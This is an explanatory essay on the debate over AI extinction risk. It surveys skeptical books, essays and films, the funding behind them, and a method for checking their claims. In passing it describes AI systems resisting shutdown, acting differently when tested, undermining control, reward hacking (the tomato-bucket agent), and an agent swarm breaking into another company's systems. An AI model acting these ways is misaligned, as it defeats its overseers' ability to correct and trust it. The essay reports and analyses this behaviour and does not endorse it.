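# Popular books and media that call AI extinction risk exaggerated, and how scientists can answer them

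## What is in dispute, and the words used for it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Several of the field's best-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have publicly warned about it. Other researchers think the warnings are mistaken, premature or harmful, and a number of popular books, essays and films present that view. The question is unsettled, so a scientist who answers one of these works can't point to an established answer the way a doctor can when answering a book against vaccines.

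Writers use the phrase "existential risk" in different senses. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That includes extinction, but also a world in which people survive with no power over what happens next. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) prefer to reserve the term for extinction, because most of the current debate is about that. They also find that both sides use terms loosely. Bengio, who warns about the risk, seems to use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms, while Aidan Gomez, who criticizes the focus on it, switches between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks".

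"Loss of control" is also broader than it sounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as advanced AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear path for people to regain it. The systems may have undermined the controls in pursuit of their own goals, or people may have given control away. A skeptic who shows that a robot war is absurd has not addressed the second possibility.

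### The argument for the risk

People who worry about extinction have two main routes in mind. Someone might use AI to do terrible damage, for example by designing a pathogen, or an AI system might pursue goals that clash with ours. The second of these gets more attention in the literature, and most popular skeptics aim at it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers will become able to build AI systems that outperform the best people at things like research, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans and carry them out. They will have strong incentives to do so.
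2. It is hard to specify exactly what we want from such a system, so some systems will end up with goals that differ from ours. The usual illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.
3. Some things help with almost any goal: staying switched on, having more resources, keeping the goal unchanged. A capable system will tend to pursue them whatever its final goal is. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
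4. When people notice the problem and try to switch the system off or change it, the system has a reason to resist. If it is capable enough, it succeeds.
5. People never get control back. They die out, or they survive without a say in their own future.

Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument also includes the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which an AI system improves itself, the improved system is better at improving itself, and the system soon becomes superintelligent (much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). Carlsmith's version relies on this much less. An author who makes runaway self-improvement look implausible therefore weakens Swoboda and colleagues' argument but leaves Carlsmith's mostly unaffected.

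Carlsmith also put numbers on it. He split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplied:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

In 2021 he estimated about a 5% chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised that to more than 10%. He called the original estimate highly unstable, and both figures are best read as a record of what one careful person thought at the time. The method is more useful than the result. It shows how two people can agree on the whole structure, differ moderately at each step, and reach very different estimates. With invented numbers, someone who gives each of the six premises a 60% chance ends up just under 5%, while someone who gives each 80% ends up at 26%.

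Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, has objected that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of ifs and fail if any one of them is false. He is right about that structure, but multiplying the probabilities of uncertain premises gives a lower probability, not zero, and Carlsmith estimated the probability of only one route to catastrophe.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a more searching objection. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims within instrumental convergence. The weakest is that power would help an agent with most goals it might have. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, but he thinks its defenders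 mostly support the weakest. He points out that money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems sometimes learn goals nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. But he replies that many of these cases involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires. He adds that language models understand quite well what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would give every living human a tumor to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

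That last piece of evidence is thin. A chat answer shows what a model understands, but much less about how it would act with real power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models are also increasingly likely to recognize when someone is testing them and to behave differently. The *Singapore Consensus* adds that today's systems do use what limited ability they have to undermine control in certain scenarios. Still, this evidence falls far short of showing a system that would disempower all of humanity, so Thorstad's central demand stands that anyone who asserts the extreme version must argue for that version. He concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the claim, which may still be true.

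### Five claims that people run together

"AI extinction risk is exaggerated" can mean at least five things, and they need different answers.

- The risk is zero. To hold this, a skeptic has to think that at least one step in the argument is impossible. The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord, for instance, has argued that superintelligence would need a more advanced class of computing than humans can produce. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, observe that people who think nobody can ever build superintelligence will typically agree that it could do harm if it existed.
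- The risk is small. Ben Goertzel, who leads projects to build general AI, thinks superintelligence is possible and worth attention, but less likely to end in catastrophe than others suggest, since its builders would have good opportunities to check its values.
- The risk is far off. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought it unlikely within 25 years and so not worth attention yet.
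- The risk is a deliberate hoax. Somebody invented the story, or spreads it while knowing it to be false, usually to sell something or to keep regulators away.
- The risk is a distraction. Talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harm that AI does today, such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. A *Nature* editorial took this line in 2023, and so have the researchers Kate Crawford and Timnit Gebru.

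These claims are partly independent. "Far off" is about timing, and someone can believe in a large risk that is sixty years away. "Distraction" is about priorities, since concern about a real risk can crowd out other work and concern about an imaginary one might not. "Hoax" is about whether the people giving the warning are sincere. They can be honest and still be wrong about extinction, and a cynical executive can profit from a correct warning.

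Skeptics often make two of the claims together. In a 2024 interview, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and added that it takes the focus away from things that matter now. She was claiming both that the risk is "small" and that it is a "distraction", so a reply about probabilities would address only the first claim.

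Most serious skeptics say that the risk is small, far off or a distraction, though some say it is impossible. Very few say that anyone made it up, so "hoax" is often the wrong word for their view. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists insults that critics have used against people who worry about AI, including "crypto-religious", "technopanic", "magical thinking" and "paranoid". Most of the insults accuse these people of being gullible or frightened, and only a few, such as "mendacious" and "opportunism", accuse them of lying.

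Claims about motives are easy to mistake for claims of a hoax. The Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the story of a coming superintelligence to "particular corridors of power" and denies that it has much to do with scientific consensus. Gebru has called the talk of existential threat a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Her charge comes closer to alleging a hoax because it implies a purpose, but the essay's claim could be true even if everyone who has warned about AI was sincere. If a scientist treats either critic as a conspiracy theorist, the critic can fairly reply that they did not allege a conspiracy.

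### Skepticism, denial and misinformation

The vocabulary for bad arguments about science comes mostly from tobacco, vaccines and climate change. It fits AI only in part.

Seth Baum, who works on global catastrophic risk, distinguishes politicized from intellectual skepticism in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). Politicized skepticism is doubt that someone voices in public for a purpose other than understanding the subject better. Intellectual, or honest, skepticism aims at better understanding. Baum's example of the politicized kind is the tobacco industry, which set up a research committee in 1954 to give the impression that scientists were still debating whether smoking causes cancer.

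The definition depends on motives, which are mostly invisible. Baum says the line is blurry, because the same remark can serve both aims and an honest belief can have political roots that the speaker does not notice. In older cases, the good evidence came from comparing what people said in different places. ExxonMobil, for example, expressed a great deal of doubt about climate change in newspaper advertisements but much less in its internal communications and peer-reviewed papers. Without evidence like that, calling a remark "politicized" is a guess about the speaker's motives.

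In 2018 Baum judged that skepticism about superintelligence was mostly honest, but warned that companies with profits at stake would have reason to exploit it. That judgment is now eight years old, so it is little evidence about any book published since. He also takes no position on whether the skeptics are right, and a politicized argument can still have a true conclusion.

Denial is a harsher word, and it implies that someone is rejecting an established finding. Psychologists who study how to rebut science denial say that skeptics change their minds when the data go against them, while deniers accept evidence only when it confirms their existing beliefs, which usually contradict the scientific consensus. There is a scientific consensus on vaccine safety and human-caused warming, but not on AI extinction risk, about which surveyed researchers disagree widely.

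Yampolskiy uses "AI risk denial" to mean unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. That consensus is largely the AI safety community's, and people tend to join that community because they already think the risk is serious, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists. He keeps "denial" for people who dismiss risks from existing AI. For future superintelligent systems, the ones at issue in the extinction debate, he says "skepticism" is the reasonable label, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test systems that do not exist.

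Baum is less convincing on misinformation. Baum (2018), in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, uses two definitions from the literature: false or inaccurate information, and information that someone presents as true and that later turns out to be false. (Disinformation is misinformation intended to deceive.) He distinguishes statements that are already clearly false from positions in an ongoing debate that may prove false later, but counts both as misinformation.

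Baum's example of a live debate is safety testing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that a dangerous AI would learn to deceive its testers before they realized it was unsafe. Goertzel expects the testers to notice the danger first. Only one of them can be right about any given system, so in Baum's view the other position is misinformation, though nobody yet knows which position that is.

This use of "misinformation" is too broad to be useful. Every open question has a wrong side, so every scientific controversy would consist partly of misinformation, and no one could tell which part. The definition Baum borrows doesn't support the label either, because it requires a claim that later turns out to be false, and these claims have not yet been shown false. By the same reasoning, if superintelligence arrives and does no harm, some of the most careful writing about its danger will have been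 misinformation. In ordinary speech the word is also an accusation, which makes it a poor name for a position that an informed colleague holds in good faith.

Baum's reason is that countering a false belief is a similar task whether or not experts have agreed that it is false, though he asks for extra caution with unresolved questions. But correcting people requires knowing the answer, so it is better to keep "misinformation" for claims that someone can show to be false now.

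A scientist can correct a statement that is false today by pointing to the facts, but she can only argue for a forecast by giving her reasons, how confident she is, and what would change her mind. A skeptic who disputes her forecast is not spreading misinformation, and neither is she if it turns out to be wrong.

Popular works often mix claims of fact with matters of judgment in a single sentence. Baum quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2018 that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across many domains), because it would be commercially dubious and because the concept is barely coherent. Pinker was wrong about the projects, since a survey had recently counted 45, including one at Harvard, his own university. Baum treats the rest as clearly false too, citing a research journal and a professional society devoted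 to the subject. But these show only that people study the concept. Its coherence is open to argument, and its commercial prospects were, in 2018, a matter of forecasting. A good reply to Pinker would have corrected his claim about the projects and argued with him about the rest.

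## The books, essays and films, and who promotes them

### Five books and two films

Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) is the oldest of the popular works that people still bring up, and probably the most widely read. Pinker argues that human life has become longer, safer and richer, and can keep improving if people hold on to reason and science. AI takes up only part of a chapter on existential threats. There he mainly objects that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with motivation, since a machine could be very good at reaching goals without wanting to dominate anyone. He also thinks false alarms do damage, because people who expect doom stop trying to solve problems. The book was a bestseller and Bill Gates called it his favorite of all time, so the argument reached many people who would never have bought a book about AI.

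Baum suspected in 2018 that Pinker's view of AI served his larger story about progress, and that Pinker might have reached his conclusion before doing the analysis. Baum said he knew of no documentation of Pinker's motives, so this was a guess.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI Snake Oil* in 2024. They mainly criticize software that companies sell as able to predict people's behavior, such as who will commit another crime or do well in a job. They give existential risk one chapter, where they take the question seriously but argue that society would do better to defend itself against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, than to try to stop anyone from building powerful AI. In LLRX's *Book Review* of a rival book, a lawyer praises them for admitting from the start that generative AI (systems that produce text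 and images) is already useful.

The rival title is *The AI Con* (2025), by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote the paper that made "stochastic parrots" a popular insult for language models. Hanna is a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and used to work on Google's Ethical AI team. The book grew out of their podcast, on which they read AI articles aloud and mock them.

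In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a mixed set of technologies, and that the hype around it helps a few companies get rich from other people's work and data. They begin with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster for humanity. The answers ran from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna say such numbers come from fantasy, and call the talk of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people from noticing the harm companies do now. They then describe some of that harm. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because a facial recognition system had matched his driver's license photo to footage of someone else. Teenagers use image generators to make fake nude pictures of their classmates.

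*The AI Con*, by Bender and Hanna, is mostly about other things and discusses extinction only in its opening pages and one of its seven chapters. Its main claim is that extinction risk is a "distraction", followed closely by the claim that the risk is "zero". On the second point, Publishers Weekly (2025) summarized the book as saying that language models can't form an intention to wage war on humanity. The con Bender and Hanna have in mind is AI as a product, though the title sounds like an accusation of a hoax. They allow that some of the people selling AI seem to believe their own marketing, so a scientist who replies that nobody invented the extinction story would be answering a claim they don't quite make.

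Reviewers disagreed about how well the book succeeds. Publishers Weekly thought it "drives home" the ways AI is changing society, though it sometimes comes close to being a string of anecdotes. The LLRX reviewer called it a polemic disguised as analysis and objected that its authors quote Ethan Mollick, a well-known expert on AI in teaching, without naming him.

Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) criticizes the futures that technology billionaires like to describe, including space colonies and an end to death. Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, rejects several beliefs, including the fear of a hostile superintelligence. He thinks this fear and the hope for such futures are connected, and that both give powerful people an excuse to neglect the present.

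*Prophecy* (2026), by Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who had earlier written a popular book on privacy, covers forecasting from ancient oracles to AI. Véliz argues that predictions about people are often a way of exercising power over them, because a confident forecast can push others into making it come true. Extinction isn't her main subject, but her argument gives readers a reason to distrust anyone who announces what AI will do, and that should include people who say it will be harmless.

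Two documentaries from early 2026 also cover the dispute. In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, interviews people who expect AI to bring catastrophe and others who expect it to bring great benefits. The film explores the disagreement more than it argues for skepticism. Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* is closer to Bender and Hanna's view, and looks for the industry's roots in the history of eugenics.

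These books are hard to rank by readership because publishers seldom release sales figures. One post on X in September 2026 probably reached more people in two days than most of the books will in years.

### What Jacob Coxon set off

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed within hours. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within ten years and admitted that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. His post had 37.2 million views by the time *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not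 going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) quoted it on 10 September.

The science writer Philip Ball, in an essay for Prospect, notes that Nick Bostrom had already made the case in *Superintelligence* in 2014, and that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people more freely. Ball guesses that Coxon was a final straw for a public already uneasy about AI. Recent events probably helped. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay calling for slower development, which kept the story going.

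The skeptics Newport, Marcus, Ball and Marx all responded within days or weeks. None of them thinks AI is harmless, and they differ over where the argument for extinction goes wrong.

Cal Newport is a computer scientist who writes bestselling books about work and attention. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or even whether one is possible, and that larger language models won't be enough. He dismisses the idea that AI systems will work out the rest by improving themselves as a 1960s notion that lets people skip the technical details.

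Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, does expect superintelligent machines eventually, but he says he has never seen a careful account of how such a machine would manage to kill every human being. A year earlier he had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known recent book on the other side. He praised it as a call to take the risk seriously but thought the part about how humanity dies was weak.

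Others made the same complaint. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* notes that when someone pressed Coxon for specifics, he offered a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a columnist relies on Michael Vermeer, a security specialist at the RAND Corporation, who calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they all depend on assumptions nobody can test. Vermeer and his colleagues had studied three ways AI might contribute to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that someone would have to overcome major obstacles but that the threat "cannot be ruled out". The column rejects the threat outright, which goes further than RAND's findings.

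The essayists also judge whether the people giving the warnings are sincere. Marcus thinks they are, and treats Hubinger's post as evidence. Newport says the more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he believes their futurist ideas are sincere and drive their recklessness. Ball thinks the industry cultivated a myth of genius for its own benefit and then came to believe it. Paris Marx, a Canadian critic who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, comes closest to doubting the honesty of the people giving the warnings. In one of two opposing essays for the news site Zeteo, Marx writes that "some in the tech industry want us to believe" we have only ten years left.

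Ball and Marcus also disagree about Coxon. Ball calls him a junior researcher and finds it odd that his resignation started a political crisis. Marcus defends him against people on the right who were spreading false claims about his career, and points out that he had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years. Marcus adds that Coxon was in a good position to say what people at these companies think, but in a much worse one to say how the world would end, a distinction the coverage often missed.

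Marcus is harshest about the movement that warns of extinction. He thinks a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies richer, because investors "toss in billions more" each time they hear that the technology could kill everyone. He also thinks it has brought safety advocates perhaps a billion dollars without producing a working solution. He offers no evidence that investors would have put in less money without the warnings. Ball objects to whose views get attention. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues in its summary line that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. In the Prospect essay, Ball develops this at length, arguing that journalists treat insiders as the experts, whether they promise paradise or ruin, and label everyone else "sceptics".

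Some doubters work more closely with AI companies. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, as calling the arguments "sci-fi" and saying they help the labs recruit.

### Hype or panic

Most of these authors are critics of the industry who call the warnings hype. Others, including Pinker and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, defend technical progress and see the warnings as panic. Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* describes fear of AI as a moral panic. He argues that AI is code that people write and run, so it has no goals of its own and no reason to kill anyone. He divides the people who call for regulation into sincere believers and opportunists who hope new rules will protect them from competitors.

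The two groups reach similar conclusions about extinction risk but disagree about nearly everything else, including how good the technology is. Bender and Hanna suspect that some of what companies sell as AI is "a fancy wrapper around some spreadsheets", while Andreessen thinks AI could improve almost everything people care about. They also want different things from governments. Andreessen wants companies to build as fast as they can. Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that rules written for "a future fantasy" would neglect "the hard work of governing the technology in front of us".

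They even disagree about who gains from the warnings. The critics say the warnings help AI companies commercially. GZERO Media observes that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them a reason to make their models sound all-powerful. It adds that a slowdown would suit them while they struggle to finance and build data centers. Donald Trump, responding to the same warnings, assumes that regulation would hurt the companies. He asks when the leaders of any industry have ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and concludes that something sinister must be going on.

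The readers differ too. Yanis Varoufakis, the left-wing former finance minister of Greece, and Timnit Gebru both praise *The AI Con*. Marx writes for subscribers to a progressive news site. The defenders of progress appeal to investors, company founders and, more recently, American conservatives. If a scientist says that AI is advancing faster than anyone expected, Marx's readers may take it as advertising, while conservatives who distrust regulation may take it as good news.

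The division isn't perfect. Newport harshly criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic and wants someone to intervene, but he is optimistic about AI progress in general and thinks most of it has little to do with those two companies. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the sellers of bad products without calling all of AI a fraud. GZERO Media makes both complaints in one article, explaining why AI companies stand to gain from hype and then comparing people alarmed about AI to the scribes who smashed early printing presses.

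### Who has called it a hoax

Unlike the writers described so far, US President Donald Trump has repeatedly said outright that somebody made the danger up. On 14 September 2026, he wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" was at work against AI and data centers, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles and put him on speaker. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump told him, as Financial Express' *Fear plays into China's hands* (2026) reports. A week later, in a post that Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026) reprints with approval, he called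 the danger more of a hoax than climate change, which he also denies.

People around Trump have been more careful with that word. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, has described the alarm as the product of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Basu (2026) writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (an operation to manipulate public opinion) connected with the coming elections, which means nearly the same thing. Vice President JD Vance said only that it felt "a bit weird" for companies to beg for regulation. Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, agreed with Trump that there was too much alarmism, which is not an accusation of fraud.

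Trump's posts contain almost no argument about AI. He talks about China, economic growth and the investigations he has faced. His posts fit Baum's description of politicized skepticism better than any of the books do. He also has money at stake. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that, according to his 2026 financial disclosures, he bought millions of dollars of shares in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. None of this shows that he privately believes the warnings, and nothing comparable to ExxonMobil's internal papers has come out.

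### Baum's forecast and the money

In 2018, Baum looked for organized funding behind skepticism about superintelligence and found almost none. Skeptics ran no advertising campaigns, and most weren't attacking the scholars they disagreed with. He thought this could change once AI was profitable enough for regulation to threaten companies' profits. Companies might then stress doubt, as the tobacco industry did, to make any regulation seem premature. He also considered that a company might instead voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation.

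Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, an American political committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports the group's claim that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The biggest named donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Andreessen, who wrote one of the best-known skeptical essays, has therefore also funded the campaign against regulation.

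A few months later a rival network, Public First, began raising money to support stricter rules. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The figures below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published after the November vote.

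| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winners among the congressional candidates it backed | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores, architect of New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

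Bores lost his primary. Sledge, working from federal records before the election, puts the two networks' combined spending on him slightly lower, at $21.3 million. The win rates are weak evidence of persuasion, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge also found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign-finance observers told him the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

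Opponents of regulation now have plenty of money, as Baum feared, but it has paid for surprisingly little argument about extinction. Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, written for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. Two of the ads made pitches unrelated to AI: one praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting back against Trump's movement, and the other praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

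The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does talk about AI, but mostly in connection with China and jobs. It doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* estimates that by March 2026 the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads that asked people to help "beat China" by giving their contact details. The group then presented its list of more than 500,000 names as a grassroots movement.

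The magazine WIRED found that it also hired influencers. The first round of posts praised American innovation in general terms. For the second, marketing agencies offered creators $5,000 per TikTok video to warn that China might overtake the United States and get their children's data. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language account of WIRED's findings, includes OpenAI's reply that it has no corporate ties to Build American AI or Leading the Future and has given them no money. That reply does not cover Brockman's personal donations. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, some creators turned the offer down because they disliked the focus on China or didn't want to turn lifestyle posts into political messages. Ecarma (2026) writes in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love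 data centers* that by September the group was also defending data centers and reported $50 million in reserves.

Two investigations found something closer to what Baum had in mind. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November 2026, concludes that somebody had "likely" paid more than 80 influencers on X, over more than a year, to share articles friendly to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention payment, but one was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link the Leading the Future network to several fake accounts, including one called "Doomers are dumb". That account posted ordinary jokes until October 2025, when it switched to posting about AI and began to argue with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI skeptic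 who had started posting about AI the same day.

This evidence calls for some caution because both investigations have ties to The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against the big AI companies. Tyler Johnston, one of the two authors, runs the group. Most of the payments are also only "likely" because they are inferred from patterns in the posts. Even so, concealed advertising that ridicules people who worry about AI is a real change from what Baum saw in 2018.

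The AI campaigns resemble the tobacco industry's in their secrecy, their use of third parties to deliver their message and their aim of avoiding regulation. The comparison fits badly in other ways, because tobacco companies were disputing a finding that the evidence increasingly supported, whereas experts still disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. Tobacco companies also argued about the science, while the AI campaigns mostly change the subject to China or jobs.

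The AI industry is also divided, so anyone who says it pays for doubt has to specify which part of it. Unlike tobacco executives, some AI executives have warned on television that their product might kill everyone. Amodei has publicly called for slower development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has agreed with him and asked for the government's help in pacing it. OpenAI's president, Brockman, funds the campaign against strict rules, but on the midterm totals the network backed by Anthropic outspent the one he backs.

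The tobacco comparison fits the best-known authors least well. Tobacco companies found scientists who would defend their products, but Bender and Hanna want people to stop buying what AI companies sell. Marcus thinks helping OpenAI and Anthropic grow could turn out to be one of humanity's worst mistakes. Ball and Marx accuse the same companies of manipulating the public. There is no sign that any of them takes industry money, and it would be strange if they did, given how strongly they criticize the industry.

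Lobbyists can still use them. Baum pointed out that other people can use honest skepticism dishonestly. A campaign against regulation, for example, could quote Marcus on extinction and leave out everything he says about the companies. That would be a good reason to criticize the campaign, but a scientist would need evidence about a particular author to say that the author serves the industry. Andreessen is the only author discussed here for whom the public record contains such evidence.

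## Checking which of the claims are false, open or right

Knowing who wrote a skeptical book and who gains from it doesn't tell a reader whether its claims are true. Few of these works are right or wrong as a whole. A single paragraph can contain an error of fact, a reasonable forecast and a guess about someone's motives, and each of those needs a different kind of check. It helps to take one claim at a time:

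1. Quote the claim exactly, with its date, and read the sentences around it. Summaries tend to make people sound more extreme than they are.
2. Decide what kind of claim it is. It may be about the past or present, about the future, about someone's motives, or about what people ought to care about. If a sentence mixes these, split it.
3. Find the strongest version. Another skeptic may have made the same point more carefully, or the text may allow a reading that is harder to refute.
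4. Check it. For a claim about the past or present, look for records and data. For a forecast, look at the reasons behind it and at how the forecaster did before. For motives, look for documents or a pattern of conduct. For values, check the facts that the judgment relies on, since nothing else about it can be checked.
5. Record a verdict and its date. "False" means that evidence available now contradicts the claim. "Right" means that an informed critic should concede it. Everything else is "open", which includes almost all forecasts and all disagreements about values.

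Check the word "so" separately. Most of the popular arguments start from something true and then draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from it.

### A worked example

Pinker's remark about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a good one to practice checking. In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from *Enlightenment Now* that Popular Science put online in February 2018, he writes that "as far as I know" there are "no projects to build an AGI". His reasons are that it would be "commercially dubious" and that "the concept is barely coherent".

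The remark contains four claims. "As far as I know" is about what Pinker knew. The statement about projects describes the world in early 2018. "Commercially dubious" is a forecast about what would be profitable. Whether the concept is coherent is a philosophical question that counting projects can't settle.

Pinker's remark was right if AGI means what he describes two paragraphs earlier, an imagined machine with "God-like omniscience and omnipotence", because nobody in 2018 was building one. But on that reading, the remark doesn't apply to the companies that were trying to build the machines that worry people, which would be able to do most of what people can do.

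If we use the ordinary meaning, AI that can reason across many domains, the claim about projects is easy to check. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to find every active project from public information. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the survey, he searched 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of conference proceedings, two online lists of projects, and the web. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. The survey appeared in November 2017, three months before Pinker's extract.

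The count has some weak points. When Baum cites the survey against Pinker, he is citing his own work. He also includes the Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain, though he acknowledges in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* that it doesn't describe itself as working on AGI. He probably missed some projects that publish little, so the institute treats 45 as a lower bound.

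The "no projects" claim is still false. DeepMind and OpenAI both said openly that they were working on AGI. Google had bought DeepMind for £400 million in 2014, and OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion. Either project is enough to refute the claim, and readers can check both without relying on Baum.

So the claim about projects was false when Pinker made it, and it was further from the truth by 2020, when an update described on the institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page found 72 projects. As Baum grants, Pinker's qualifier, "as far as I know", may well be accurate, which is a good reason to call Pinker mistaken and not dishonest.

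The other two claims are open. Investors have since put enormous sums into AGI, but Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion last year on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to a leaked prospectus described by the Los Angeles Times. On coherence, Ball argues in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that companies define AGI as whatever human abilities they can measure and sell, which makes it "scientifically meaningless" as a description of human intelligence.

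Pinker's mistake also doesn't weaken his main arguments, which are about intelligence and motivation.

### "Language models only recombine text, so they can't be dangerous"

A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Critics such as Bender infer that it has no understanding and no intentions. Whether they are right is still open, but the answer matters less than both sides tend to assume, because a machine can outperform people without understanding what it does. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 without understanding anything in the ordinary sense.

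The conclusion, that such systems can't be dangerous, is a claim about the present, so recent results and incidents can test it.

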